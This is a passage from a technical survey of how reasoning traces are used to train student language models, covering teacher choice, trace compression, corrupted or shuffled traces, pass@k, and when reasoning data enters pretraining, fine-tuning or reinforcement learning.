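Hwang and colleagues think that the middle of a trace is often redundant, full of repeated checks and abandoned attempts, and that the student can fill it in if it is missing. They looked at attention, the mechanism by which a transformer draws on earlier tokens, and found that a model writing its answer draws mostly on the beginning and end of the trace. When they deleted parts of finished traces and had a model answer again, without any training, deleting the middle changed the answers least.

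The gains in the table are small, between one and two points, or roughly one problem out of 30 on AIME 2024. In the *s1* experiment, the "full" traces were also cut off at 20,000 tokens, so some of the longest would have lost their endings, which the other method keeps. The result is good evidence that a student can do without a fifth of the text, but weaker evidence that removing it helps.

It is also consistent with *Compress-Distill*. Hwang and colleagues removed about 20% of the tokens and left the rest as the teacher wrote it, while Griot and colleagues removed around 80% to 90% and reworded the rest. Traces probably contain some unnecessary text, but much less than their length suggests.

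### Why the strongest model may not be the best teacher

Guha and colleagues had three reasoning models answer the same questions, then trained a copy of the same 7-billion-parameter student on each model's traces. QwQ-32B was the best teacher overall. The student trained on its traces for mathematics questions averaged 71.6% on mathematics tests, compared with 64.8% for the one trained on R1's. Yet R1 outperforms QwQ by 8 points on GPQA Diamond and 9 on a programming benchmark. Being weaker doesn't in itself make a model a better teacher, since the smallest of the three, Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus, was by far the worst, with a student average of 49.0%.

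The same pattern appears with the thousand questions from *s1*. The student scored 56.7% on AIME 2024 and 63.6% on GPQA Diamond when trained on R1's traces, compared with 40.0% and 51.5% when trained on traces from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

The most careful comparison of teachers is by Li, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*. They took about 500,000 mathematics problems and collected a correct trace for each from both gpt-oss-120b and an updated version of R1, two models of comparable ability. The problems were identical, and each student trained for about the same number of steps on either set. These are averages over five mathematics tests:

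| Student | Trained on R1's traces | Trained on gpt-oss traces |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.5% | 54.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 71.5% | 76.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.5% | 50.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.4% | 62.7% |

Every student model learned more from gpt-oss's traces than from R1's, and the Llama student learned far more. R1's traces are longer, so its students might have needed more training or a higher limit on answer length. Li and colleagues tripled the number of training steps and the length limit, but the gap remained.

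The students' training loss settled at 0.2 to 0.3 on R1's traces and at about 0.6 on the gpt-oss traces, so by the usual measure R1's were easier to learn. Some developers choose traces to which the student already gives a high probability, on the theory that these suit it best. Following that rule here would have meant choosing the worse teacher every time. The loss on R1's traces was lower largely because they contain more routine tokens, such as those in simple sums, which the student predicts almost perfectly. The two losses were much closer on words that guide the reasoning, such as "thus" or "perhaps".

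Li and colleagues also had a language model label every step of the reasoning to look for other differences. In R1's traces, 33% of the steps propose a new idea and 62% continue an existing one, versus 23% and 75% in gpt-oss's. R1 follows one proposal immediately with another 53% of the time, compared with 34% for gpt-oss. The student models learned these patterns, and those trained on R1's traces sometimes returned to ideas they had already abandoned.

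Two experiments support the view that this branching causes the harm. When Li and colleagues deleted 10% of the steps at random, models trained on gpt-oss's traces got noticeably worse, while models trained on R1's hardly changed, as one would expect if many of R1's steps lead nowhere. They also filtered R1's traces by how many steps contained words such as "perhaps" and "alternatively". For Qwen3-8B, training on the 80% of traces with the least branching raised the average score from 57.4% to 59.4%, while training on the 80% with the most branching lowered it to 56.4%. Training on the shortest 80% lowered it to 54.5%.

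Length alone doesn't explain the trouble with R1's traces. Branching explains at most part of it, since the filter recovered only about two of the five points between the teachers. Second thoughts can also help students, as Guha and colleagues' student collapsed without them. A filter that looks for words can't always distinguish checking a step from jumping to a new idea, because both can begin with "wait".

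*Compress-Distill* offers some independent support, although it was designed to study something else. In all seven comparisons, students trained on full traces from gpt-oss did as well as or better than those trained on full traces from Qwen3.5, and the gpt-oss traces were about half as long. However, the 8,192-token limit on answers probably helped the gpt-oss students.

### Small students and long traces

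A teacher that suits a large student may not suit a small one. Yu and colleagues describe several studies in which weaker models struggled to learn the complex patterns in long traces. In one of these, from 2025, a different Li and others suggest mixing in shorter traces or traces from a smaller teacher. Ding and others instead train a medium-sized model first and have it write the traces for the small model.

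Shorter traces alone don't seem to solve the problem. In *Compress-Distill*, even the student with 0.8 billion parameters did best when trained on full traces, with either teacher. Its smallest gap between full and compressed traces was 2 points, with Qwen3.5 as the teacher and the less resource-intensive form of fine-tuning. In another case, after training on compressed traces, it failed to stop before the token limit on 23% of the questions. However, a summary of a strong model's reasoning may still take steps that are too big for a small student, and a trace from a smaller teacher is likely to differ in more than length.

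The type of student model matters as well as its size. When Li and colleagues switched the teacher from gpt-oss to R1, Llama 3.1 8B lost 21 points, while Qwen3-8B lost 5. A developer who chose a teacher based on results from a different student could easily choose badly.

### Harder problems and more varied ones

Hard problems generally make better training material than easy ones. Ye and colleagues built three sets of 500 problems, had R1 solve them all, and trained the same 32-billion-parameter student model separately on each set. The easiest set came from the two lowest levels of MATH, the next from its upper levels, and the hardest from past AIME exams. The student trained on the hardest set did best on AIME 2024, scoring 51.5%, and the choice of problems made a difference of 16 points on that exam. That student also did best on MATH-500, at 91.2%, even though the two easier sets came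 from MATH itself, so its advantage probably doesn't come only from practice on past AIME exams.

Guha and colleagues found that the best way to filter code questions was to keep those a language model rated hardest. For mathematics and science, keeping the questions that a model had answered at greatest length worked better. These filters beat random selection by 4 to 6 points in mathematics and code.

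The evidence on variety is mixed. Muennighoff and colleagues found that training on 1,000 questions spread evenly across subjects gave lower AIME scores than training on 1,000 random questions, but that spreading questions across subjects worked well once they had removed the easy ones. Guha and colleagues' student model averaged 41.3% across all subjects when its code questions came from their two best sources, and 36.4% when they came from sixteen. They conclude that quality matters more than variety, but they added the sources in order of quality, so the more varied sets also contained worse questions. The experiment therefore can't show what effect variety would have among equally good sources.

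Harder problems also tend to have longer traces. In *Compress-Distill*, Qwen3.5's traces average about 1,750 characters for simple arithmetic problems and 18,700 for GPQA Diamond. Any method that picks hard problems therefore picks long traces, and vice versa. Yu and colleagues cite a study by Shen and others in which length mattered more than difficulty, but warn that many conclusions in this field are only correlations. Longer traces may also have a different structure, come from a different teacher or give the student more tokens to learn from.

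Ye and colleagues sorted solutions to the same 500 problems into five levels of quality. Training on the best solutions instead of the worst raised AIME 2024 scores by about 15 points. Difficulty can't explain the gap, because the problems were the same. But the better solutions contained more explanation and checking, and student models trained on them wrote longer answers, so quality and length rose together.

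## Does the model learn to reason or only to sound like it?

Student models trained on good traces score higher, but researchers disagree about what the models learn. Some think fine-tuning mostly teaches the form of reasoning, such as working in steps, going back over them and putting the answer in the right place. Others think the student learns to do things it couldn't do before.

If the student learns only the form of reasoning, training on traces with wrong content should work almost as well as training on correct ones, and a few examples should be enough. The student should also solve only problems it could already have solved given enough attempts. If it learns to reason, wrong content should seriously hurt its performance, and it should solve problems it could not solve before, even with many attempts, including kinds it never trained on.

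A model that solves most competition problems isn't only sounding like a reasoner, but its training may have elicited an ability it already had from pretraining rather than created a new one. A higher score is consistent with either explanation. Most experiments on this question start from a model that already knows a lot of mathematics, which makes it hard to tell which explanation is right.

### Wrong numbers and shuffled steps

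Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, damaged the content and the structure of traces separately. They took 4,618 correct traces written by QwQ-32B-Preview, an earlier version of Alibaba's QwQ, and trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on altered copies. For one test of content, they used the same number of traces with wrong final answers instead. The scores are averages over four mathematics tests:

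| Training traces | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 56.7% |
| Correct | 66.3% |
| Ending in wrong answers | 63.1% |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| Sentences with words such as "wait" removed | 63.0% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| All steps deleted, leaving only the final write-up | 49.5% |
| All steps replaced with steps from other problems | 44.5% |

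Most damage to the content lowered scores by three or four points, while shuffling the steps removed the whole benefit of training. The student trained on shuffled traces still sounded like a reasoner, and more than 92% of its responses began with a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", before there was anything to reconsider. Sounding like a reasoner therefore gave no benefit by itself, and the gain depended on steps that followed from one another.

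The odds help explain the result for digits. If a program replaces 70% of the digits with random ones from 0 to 9, the correct digit still appears 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 37% of the time, and each wrong digit appears 7% of the time. A student that learns these odds and picks the most likely digit will still add correctly. When the program replaces every digit, all ten are equally likely, so the student can't learn from them which one is right. Random errors cancel out over many examples, so this test shows that students tolerate them but doesn't show that students ignore the content of the traces.

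The student can also predict much of the content before it trains on the traces. When Li, Xi and colleagues compared R1 and gpt-oss as teachers, about 55% of tokens had a loss below 0.1 before this training. The highest losses were mostly on words that set the direction of the argument. For a sample of these words in R1's traces, training cut the average loss from 3.5 to 1.5. A student that is already good at arithmetic therefore learns mainly when to continue, check or change direction.

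This looks more like eliciting an ability than creating one. Li, Cao and colleagues also got similar scores with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. LoRA tends to do poorly when a model has to learn a lot of new knowledge, so this result also suggests elicitation. But their student already scored 56.7% without this training, and neither result shows whether it can now solve problems it couldn't before.

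### Ten examples

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Emperor's New Reasoning*, reduced the training data to almost nothing. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model specialised in mathematics, on ten short worked examples for each test and went through them 20 times. They then spoiled the examples in various ways:

| Ten training examples | Average over five tests |
|---|---|
| None | 37.8% |
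| Correct | 64.0% |
| Wrong answers | 62.6% |
| Steps out of order | 52.4% |
| Garbled characters | 51.6% |
| Steps that don't match the solution | 46.7% |
| Answers without steps | 8.3% |

Ten examples can't teach a model the mathematics in these tests, which range from primary school to olympiad level, so nearly all of the 26-point gain must come from knowledge the model already had. The last row supports this, since ten bare answers made the same model look almost incapable of mathematics.

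But the content of the traces did matter. Training on traces with mismatched steps lost about two thirds of the gain, and on one test, MATH-500, the model did worse than it had without training. Only traces with wrong final answers did almost no harm, and such traces can still be mostly sound.

The effect also depends heavily on the base model. The table gives averages over six tests and includes the version of each model that its developer trained to follow instructions:

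| Base model | Before | After ten examples | Developer's trained version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 34.5% | 57.3% | 61.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.4% | 53.0% | 57.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.6% | 11.2% | 38.9% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 9.9% | 10.2% | 37.8% |

Ten examples produced 86% of the improvement from the developer's own training for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but only 1% for DeepSeek-Math-7B. The experiment doesn't show whether the weaker models lacked an ability that the developers' training later supplied or needed more than ten examples to pick up even the format.

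Yang and colleagues conclude that most of the gains from fine-tuning come from imitating a format. They saw no further benefit when they used up to 2,500 examples per source instead of ten. This is good evidence about fine-tuning on short solutions when the base model is strong in mathematics. It is weak evidence about long traces with self-correction, which they didn't test. When Guha and colleagues trained on such traces, scores were still rising at 1.2 million examples.

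### A trace from the wrong maze

One way to rule out an existing ability is to train a model from scratch. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, did this with transformers of about 380 million parameters, which they trained to find a path through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. The training traces came from A*, a standard search program that explores the most promising squares first. Each line of a trace records a square that A* has found or finished with, its distance from the start and an estimate of its distance from the goal. A program can therefore check every line, which is impossible with ordinary prose.

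Valmeekam and colleagues trained one set of models on 500,000 mazes with correct search traces. For another set, they shuffled the traces so that each maze came with the right path but a trace from a different maze.

| Training data | Mazes without loops | Random-wall mazes | Cave-like mazes, unseen in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paths only | 10.0% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Correct traces | 79.9% | 56.2% | 62.1% |
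| Traces from other mazes | 83.3% | 89.1% | 95.4% |

The first column of scores is for models trained on mazes without loops, and the other two are for models trained on random-wall mazes. The models trained on swapped traces never produced a valid trace, but they found more paths than the models trained on correct traces.

These models had no earlier ability for training to elicit, so training must have created the skill. But it can't have done so by teaching them to follow the search in the trace, because that search was through a different maze. *Beyond Semantics* therefore undermines the usual link between the two questions, since a model can gain a new ability from reasoning text without learning the reasoning the text describes.

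Nobody knows for certain why the swapped traces help. They still contain general information about grids, such as which squares are neighbours, which the model trained only on paths never received. They also give the model thousands of extra tokens to compute with. Wei and colleagues' row of dots also added tokens and didn't help, but their model had never been trained with dots. *State over Tokens* (2025) proposes that reasoning tokens carry the state of a computation from one step to the next, and that their meaning as English may be a poor guide to what they do.

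*Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) goes further and objects to treating such text as thought at all, including the famous "aha moment" in R1-Zero's output. The maze results make that caution reasonable, but they don't show that a large model's prose is equally empty. When Li, Cao and colleagues filled traces with steps from other problems, their student model got much worse. A pretrained model already relies on what it has written, so training it to write irrelevant steps can disrupt a process that works. The altered traces in that study were also jumbled, whereas each swapped maze trace was coherent throughout. Valmeekam and colleagues found that swapping only some of the maze traces lowered accuracy, which recovered as the swapped share approached 100%. They suggest that consistency matters more than correctness. They also report broadly similar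 results from fine-tuning a pretrained model, Qwen3-8B, on mazes.

### Wrong traces from a model, right ones from people

Developers usually throw away traces with wrong answers. Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Shape of Thought*, trained small models on them and compared the results with training on correct human solutions. Gemma-2-27B-IT, an open Google model, wrote 64 solutions to each problem, and the researchers sorted these by whether the final answer was right. The table shows their results for a student with 2 billion parameters, Gemma-2-2B:

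| Test | Human solutions | Model's traces, wrong answers | Model's traces, right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 29% | 40% | 38% |
| MATH-500 | 17% | 19% | 23% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 22% | 26% | 29% |

One explanation is that model-written text is easier for the student to learn from. At the start of training, the student's loss was 0.86 on the human solutions to MATH and about 0.58 on either kind of model trace. To test this explanation, Chandra and colleagues had the larger Gemma model rephrase the human solutions without changing the mathematics. Training on the rephrased versions raised the score on MATH-500 from 17% to 20%. For a student with 9 billion parameters, it raised the score from 30% to 37%, more than the model's own correct traces did. But rephrasing made the text only slightly more predictable to the base model, so it may have helped in some other way, perhaps by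 making the steps clearer.

Another explanation is that the reasoning in the traces with wrong answers often had only minor errors. Chandra and colleagues read ten of these traces and found only minor problems in six. Of ten traces with right answers, four were fundamentally flawed. One of these counts the ways to choose four courses from six, including English and at least one of two mathematics courses. It adds three overlapping cases of three ways each and gets 9, which happens to be the right answer.

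Chandra and colleagues then made traces that really were wrong. They asked the larger model for solutions full of invented formulas and false lemmas, and mixed these with correct traces:

| Share of thoroughly flawed traces | MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| 0% | 23% |
| 25% | 18% |
| 50% | 14% |
| 75% | 12% |
| 100% | 8% |

All five sets had about the same starting loss, so they were about equally close to the student's own writing, and only the soundness of the content changed much. The score fell by almost two thirds, to below the 12% that the student scored with no training. Correctness therefore matters a great deal once the style is fixed, despite the subtitle of *Shape of Thought*, "When Distribution Matters More than Correctness". However, a wrong final answer isn't a good measure of how sound the reasoning is.

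The wrong traces may have had another advantage on GSM8K, because they probably covered harder problems, which tend to make better training material. They could come only from the 594 problems that the larger model sometimes failed, while the researchers picked the correct traces at random from a much larger set.

Chandra and colleagues also used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Their student models solved none of these puzzles with no examples in the prompt, and at most 16% with four. After training on wrong traces they solved 16% to 21%, and after training on right ones, 34% to 38%. The scores with four examples show that at least some of the ability behind this rise from zero was there before training.

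### Problems the model couldn't solve before

Pass-at-k is the usual way to look for a new ability. It is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem is right, averaged over a set of problems. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each independent attempt, then for that problem

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1 - p)^k$$

Suppose a test has three problems. The first three rows below give the chance of solving each in one attempt, and the last two give the overall scores:

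| | Before training | After, if training only elicits | After, if training also creates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem A | 50% | 95% | 95% |
| Problem B | 5% | 50% | 50% |
| Problem C | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Pass@1 | 18% | 48% | 52% |
| Pass@100 | 66% | 67% | 100% |

Ordinary tests measure pass@1, which rises sharply in both cases. Only pass@100 distinguishes them, because the untrained model solves problem B at least once in almost every run of 100 attempts but never solves problem C.

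Yu and colleagues cite two studies of this kind, by Yue and others and by Matsutani and others, which suggest that fine-tuning on traces increases the number of problems a model can solve. The second study's title, "RL squeezes, SFT expands", contrasts this with reinforcement learning. The contrast is plausible because reinforcement learning can reward only what the model already produces now and then, while a teacher can supply something new.

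Li, Cao and colleagues compared one attempt by a fine-tuned student with the best of several attempts by the same model before fine-tuning. On a set of olympiad problems, the student did about as well as the best of 2 to 16 attempts by the original model, whose best result was still improving after 128 attempts. Models that gained little from repeated attempts, such as Llama 3.1 8B, also gained little from fine-tuning. Both findings suggest that the traces mostly brought out abilities the models already had.

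But in this comparison, a program that knew the answers picked the untrained model's best attempt, while the student had to settle on one answer by itself. If the student did so by trying several approaches in one trace and keeping the one that worked, it learned to choose among its own ideas. The untrained model couldn't do that reliably, so this skill seems to be more than form.

Pass-at-k also has weaknesses that pull in opposite directions:

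- **It can credit a model with an ability it lacks.** AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that guesses evenly has a 23% chance of hitting the right one at least once in 256 attempts.
- **It can miss an ability that a model has.** If a model fails a problem 256 times in a row, its true chance of success could still be as high as about 1%.
- **Attempts differ in length.** On AIME 2024, Li, Cao and colleagues' student wrote about 15,900 tokens per problem after training on long traces, compared with 825 before. With the same number of attempts, the student gets to write 19 times as much.

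Another approach is to look inside the model. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Robustness in Finetuned Reasoning Models* compares a model's features, which are patterns of internal activity, before and after fine-tuning. It concludes that fine-tuning repurposes reasoning abilities in the base model rather than creating new ones. Strengthening the relevant features in the base model without fine-tuning improved its performance by 3.46%. This supports the idea that the features were already useful, but the gain is small compared with those that fine-tuning often brings.

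If an experiment doesn't separate eliciting an ability from creating one, a developer can't tell from it whether the same data would work on another model. Traces that elicit an ability will do little for a base model that lacks it, just as the ten examples did little for DeepSeek-Math-7B. A model's test scores before it is trained on traces are also a poor guide to what it could do, since training on ten examples might raise them by more than 20 points.

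### New combinations of old steps

In *Compositional Generalization from Learned Skills via CoT Training*, Yao, Ren and colleagues (2025) looked for a new ability in a model small enough to control completely. They trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on invented facts about 2,000 entities and 200 relations, analogous to "the capital of the United States is Washington, D.C." The model also learned two-step questions, analogous to "who is the mayor of the capital of the United States?" One version had to give the final answer immediately, while the other first wrote the intermediate entity, which in this example is Washington, D.C.

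Yao and colleagues taught the model 5% of the single facts without ever using them in a two-step training question. The test then combined these facts in pairs of relations that were absent from training. The model that answered immediately learned to answer new questions with familiar pairs after very long training, but didn't learn unfamiliar pairs even after millions of updates. The model that wrote the intermediate step mastered familiar pairs within about 4,000 updates and could also answer questions with unfamiliar pairs.

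Yao and colleagues explain the difference by splitting the probability of an answer *a* to a question *q* according to the intermediate entity *e*:

$$\Pr(a \mid q) = \sum_{e} \Pr(e \mid q)\,\Pr(a \mid q, e)$$

A model trained without traces has to learn the left-hand side directly, and 200 relations can form 40,000 ordered pairs. A model trained with traces learns the two factors on the right, each a single lookup, and can then answer a new pair by doing one lookup after the other.

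This is better evidence of real learning than a higher score on a mathematics test, because the researchers knew everything in the training data. The model did something new by combining two steps it had practised separately, but nothing in the experiment required it to invent a new kind of step. *Compositional Generalization from Learned Skills via CoT Training* also finds that errors in the second step made little difference when they affected fewer than 20% of the training traces, but errors in both steps did much more harm.

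The maze results are less encouraging. Valmeekam and colleagues trained a model on 50,000 mazes whose correct traces were 1,000 to 3,500 tokens long. On new mazes in that range, the model found a path 68% of the time. Its success rate fell to 35% when the correct trace was 3,500 to 4,000 tokens long, and to 16% at 4,000 to 4,500 tokens. A* works equally well at all these lengths, so the model can't have learned the full procedure, even though every training trace was a perfect record of it. Mistakes have far more room to build up over several thousand tokens than over two lookups.

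### Memorising or generalising

The best-known claim about fine-tuning and new problems is the title of a 2025 study by Chu and others, "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes" (SFT is supervised fine-tuning and RL is reinforcement learning). According to Yu and colleagues, the study used a navigation task and a card game in which the player has to make 24. Performance on unfamiliar versions of these tasks kept falling as fine-tuning went on. An unfamiliar version of a card game might count a jack as 11 when it counted as 10 in training.

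A steady fall means the model ended up worse than it started, so training must have damaged an ability it already had. This is a different failure from not learning a general method. Other studies in the survey report similar damage. Huan and others found that models got worse at general tasks after fine-tuning on mathematics, and two more teams attributed forgetting to training on text from other sources.

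Ren and others replied in 2026 that the outcome depends on how long training lasts, how good the data is and how capable the base model is. They found that performance on unfamiliar tasks fell and then recovered as training continued. Researchers who stopped at the low point would see only memorisation. This fits Kopiczko and colleagues' finding that a single pass over long traces leaves most of the benefit unused.

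The reply doesn't settle the matter, because Jin and others found the reverse pattern, an early improvement followed by a decline. Yu and colleagues suggest that the two teams' different tasks may explain this. Lin and others found that varying the wording of the prompts could make fine-tuning generalise better than reinforcement learning. Tian and others found that training on incorrect traces improved performance on unfamiliar tasks. Chu and others' result is therefore probably right for the conditions they tested, but it doesn't apply to all fine-tuning.

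Li, Cao and colleagues measured some side effects of training a student model on 17,000 of R1's traces in mathematics and code. Its scores for general knowledge and following instructions fell by only about a point each. But its score on primary-school mathematics in several languages fell from 42.3% to 33.7%, even though it had become much better at competition mathematics in English.

A good reasoner should spend more effort on harder problems, so another test of whether a student has learned more than a style is whether it writes more when a problem is harder. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026) compares models with people on six kinds of reasoning task, including arithmetic and syllogisms. It finds that students trained by distillation copy their teacher's wordiness, but not how the teacher adjusts its effort to difficulty. It concludes that reinforcement learning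 leads a model's effort to match people's, and that distillation loses this match.

Li, Cao and colleagues' student did adjust the length of its traces, at least between tests, writing about 4,000 tokens per problem on MATH-500 and four times as many on the harder AIME 2024. The maze results suggest how both findings could be true. A model trained on mazes without loops wrote longer traces for harder mazes of the same kind, with a rank correlation of 0.98, but the correlation disappeared on random-wall mazes. Students may learn how much to write for the kinds of problem in their training data without learning to judge difficulty in general.

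## When in training should reasoning data be used?

The value of reasoning data depends on what a model has already learned. Ten worked examples greatly improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B but did almost nothing for DeepSeek-Math-7B. Developers can add reasoning data during pretraining, mid-training or supervised fine-tuning. Mid-training comes after pretraining, and in it the model keeps learning to predict text, but from a smaller, more carefully chosen collection. Developers can also skip example traces and go straight to reinforcement learning, as DeepSeek did with R1-Zero.

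### Reasoning data in pretraining

Pretraining is the hardest stage to study, because it is expensive and developers seldom publish their data. At Nvidia, Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025), in *Front-Loading Reasoning*, pretrained four 8-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on a trillion tokens of text. One was trained only on general text. For the other three, 20% of the tokens came from reasoning data in question-and-answer form. This data was Guha and colleagues' 1.2 million examples for one model, a much larger and more varied set of uneven quality for another, and both sets for the third.

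All four models then went through fine-tuning on the small, high-quality set, and two of them went on to reinforcement learning:

| Reasoning data in pretraining | After pretraining | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7% | 29.9% | 37.9% |
| Small, high-quality set | 55.0% | 37.3% | Not run |
| Large, varied set | 64.1% | 46.7% | Not run |
| Both | 64.1% | 51.0% | 56.7% |

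The tests differ between columns, so only scores in the same column are comparable. After reinforcement learning, the model with both sets scored 45% on AIME 2024, compared with 12% for the model with no reasoning data in pretraining.

Akter and colleagues also doubled the fine-tuning data for the model pretrained without reasoning data. It scored 34.0%, still below the weakest model pretrained with reasoning data. They conclude that fine-tuning can't make up for a lack of reasoning data in pretraining, but they tested only a doubling, and the other models had trained on 200 billion extra tokens of reasoning text.

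Later training may also have widened the gap by harming the model without reasoning data. On MMLU and MMLU-Pro, two tests of academic knowledge, that model fell from an average of 47% after pretraining to 39% at the end of training. The model with both sets rose from 54% to 65%. The testing method changed in between, which could account for some of the drop.

The large, varied set helped far more in pretraining, although the small set was repeated to fill 200 billion tokens, which may have held it back. In fine-tuning, the small set was much better. The three models with reasoning data in pretraining averaged 45.0% after fine-tuning on the small set, compared with 31.5% after fine-tuning on the large one.

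Mid-training is a way to add reasoning data early that takes less computation. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) tested it on synthetic problems to control exactly what the model had practised. With the same total computation, mid-training followed by reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on the hardest unfamiliar problems.

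### What reinforcement learning can strengthen

Reinforcement learning rewards the model's own attempts, so a habit has to appear in some of them before training can strengthen it. Suppose a model shows some habit, such as checking its answer, in a share π<sub>*b*</sub> of its attempts. Those attempts earn an average reward *r<sub>b</sub>*, and all attempts together average *r̄*. If a single raw score determines how often the habit appears, training pushes that score up in proportion to

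$$\pi_b\,(r_b - \bar{r})$$

Say that attempts with the habit succeed 60% of the time and the rest 30%:

| Share of attempts with the habit | Average reward | Push on the habit |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.33 | 0.027 |
| 0.1% | 0.3003 | 0.0003 |
| 0% | 0.3 | 0 |

The habit is equally useful in every row, but training reinforces it 90 times less strongly when it is rare, and not at all when it never appears. If the model makes 16 attempts at each question, a habit that appears once in a thousand attempts will be missing from all 16 attempts for 98% of questions.

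Reinforcement learning can still make rare behaviour common. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, pretrained small models on human chess games, fine-tuned them on traces that list possible continuations, and then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes raised a correct move from a probability below 5% into the model's top three, but it also more often strengthened wrong moves that the model already preferred. The model sometimes plays a move with a probability of a few percent, so these improvements are consistent with the formula.

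Models with lower pretraining loss also did better after reinforcement learning, with a rank correlation as strong as 0.99. Weakly pretrained models gained little from reinforcement learning. Shen and colleagues found a similar pattern in a billion-parameter language model trained on mathematical text.

### Priming a model with habits

The same reinforcement learning can therefore work well on one model and poorly on another. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.2 3B on Countdown puzzles. One puzzle is to make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4, which can be done with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with similarly low scores, but after 250 training steps Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%.

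Gandhi and colleagues looked for four habits in the models' attempts:

- **Verification** is checking a result against what the problem requires.
- **Backtracking** is dropping an approach that isn't working and trying another.
- **Subgoal setting** is breaking a problem into smaller steps.
- **Backward chaining** is working back from the target.

Qwen showed all four habits more often than Llama before any reinforcement learning. To test whether this caused the difference, the team "primed" Llama with a small amount of fine-tuning on Countdown traces that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote to display chosen habits. After priming with backtracking, alone or alongside other habits, Llama improved substantially under reinforcement learning, and in the best cases it matched or exceeded Qwen. When the traces were empty or full of placeholder tokens, it stayed at around 30% to 35%, so practice at writing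 longer responses wasn't enough.

In the Countdown experiment, priming with wrong solutions that showed the right habits worked as well as priming with correct ones. But Chandra and colleagues found that thoroughly flawed traces made a student much worse, possibly because their student had no reinforcement learning afterwards. In the Countdown experiment, reinforcement learning rewarded right answers, so priming only had to supply habits that training could then strengthen or weaken. After Llama was primed with all four habits, reinforcement learning strengthened verification and backtracking and weakened the other two.

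Priming on Countdown traces might help only with Countdown, so the team also tried a broader source. They sorted documents from OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages, into a set rich in the four habits and a set with almost none. Qwen2.5-32B rewrote both sets as questions, thoughts and answers, with 8.3 million tokens in each. Llama improved about as much as Qwen under reinforcement learning after further pretraining on the habit-rich set, but improved little after further pretraining on the other. The same model rewrote both sets, so its writing style can't explain the difference.

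Both experiments measured success on Countdown, where trial and error helps, so models that backtrack have an advantage. Gandhi and colleagues expect other habits to help on other tasks.

### Single moves and whole lines

The data used before reinforcement learning can also affect whether the later reasoning matches the answer. Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026), in *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on several kinds of chess data and then trained it by reinforcement learning on four chess tasks, such as choosing the best of five moves. The two most effective kinds contained no prose at all:

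| | Best Move | Best Line |
|---|---|---|
| What the model learns to write | The best move | The best four to six moves, counting both sides, and how much the position changes in value |
| Reinforcement learning | Less stable | More stable |
| Final performance | Strong | About as strong |
| Reasoning after reinforcement learning | Often disconnected from the chosen move | Mostly consistent with the chosen move |

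The model trained on single moves kept improving at chess while its written reasoning stopped supporting its choices. Dionisopoulos and colleagues suggest that it had learned to pick strong moves internally but not to explain them, so its reasoning may have been a justification for a move it had already chosen. The Best Line examples, by contrast, gave the model practice writing out what follows from a move. The rewards depended on the answers, so they did not directly discourage a mismatch between the reasoning and the move.

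The study used the language model gpt-oss-120b to judge whether the reasoning agreed with the final answer. Agreement is a weaker standard than faithfulness, since a trace can agree with a move without having led to it. The study was also limited to one base model.

Prose explanations of good reasoning didn't necessarily help. One dataset described a chess program's search in words, including the bad moves it rejected, and training on it alone gave poor results. Much of the text was stock phrasing. After brief training, a small model assigned a probability above 99.5% to 71% of the tokens in unseen examples, compared with 24% for Best Line. A model learns almost nothing from tokens this predictable. But adding a little of every dataset to Best Move or Best Line improved the results.

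### How much fine-tuning to do first

In *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning*, Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for the best time to switch from fine-tuning to reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on up to 889,000 of R1's traces and started reinforcement learning from copies of the model saved at different points in fine-tuning. For each run, they estimated a ceiling, the score the model would approach with unlimited reinforcement learning.

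An early checkpoint had a ceiling of 80.7 points. After ten times as much fine-tuning, when the loss on unseen traces had levelled off, the ceiling was 84.0. Fine-tuning had already reached 77.3 of those points, leaving 6.7 to gain. This paper found that early checkpoints make worse starting points and calls an early switch "consistently suboptimal", although Yu and colleagues cite it as evidence that they make better ones. The ceilings are extrapolations, but measured scores for Llama 3.2 3B show the same pattern, with the best early checkpoint leading to 65.5 points and a later one to 70.4.

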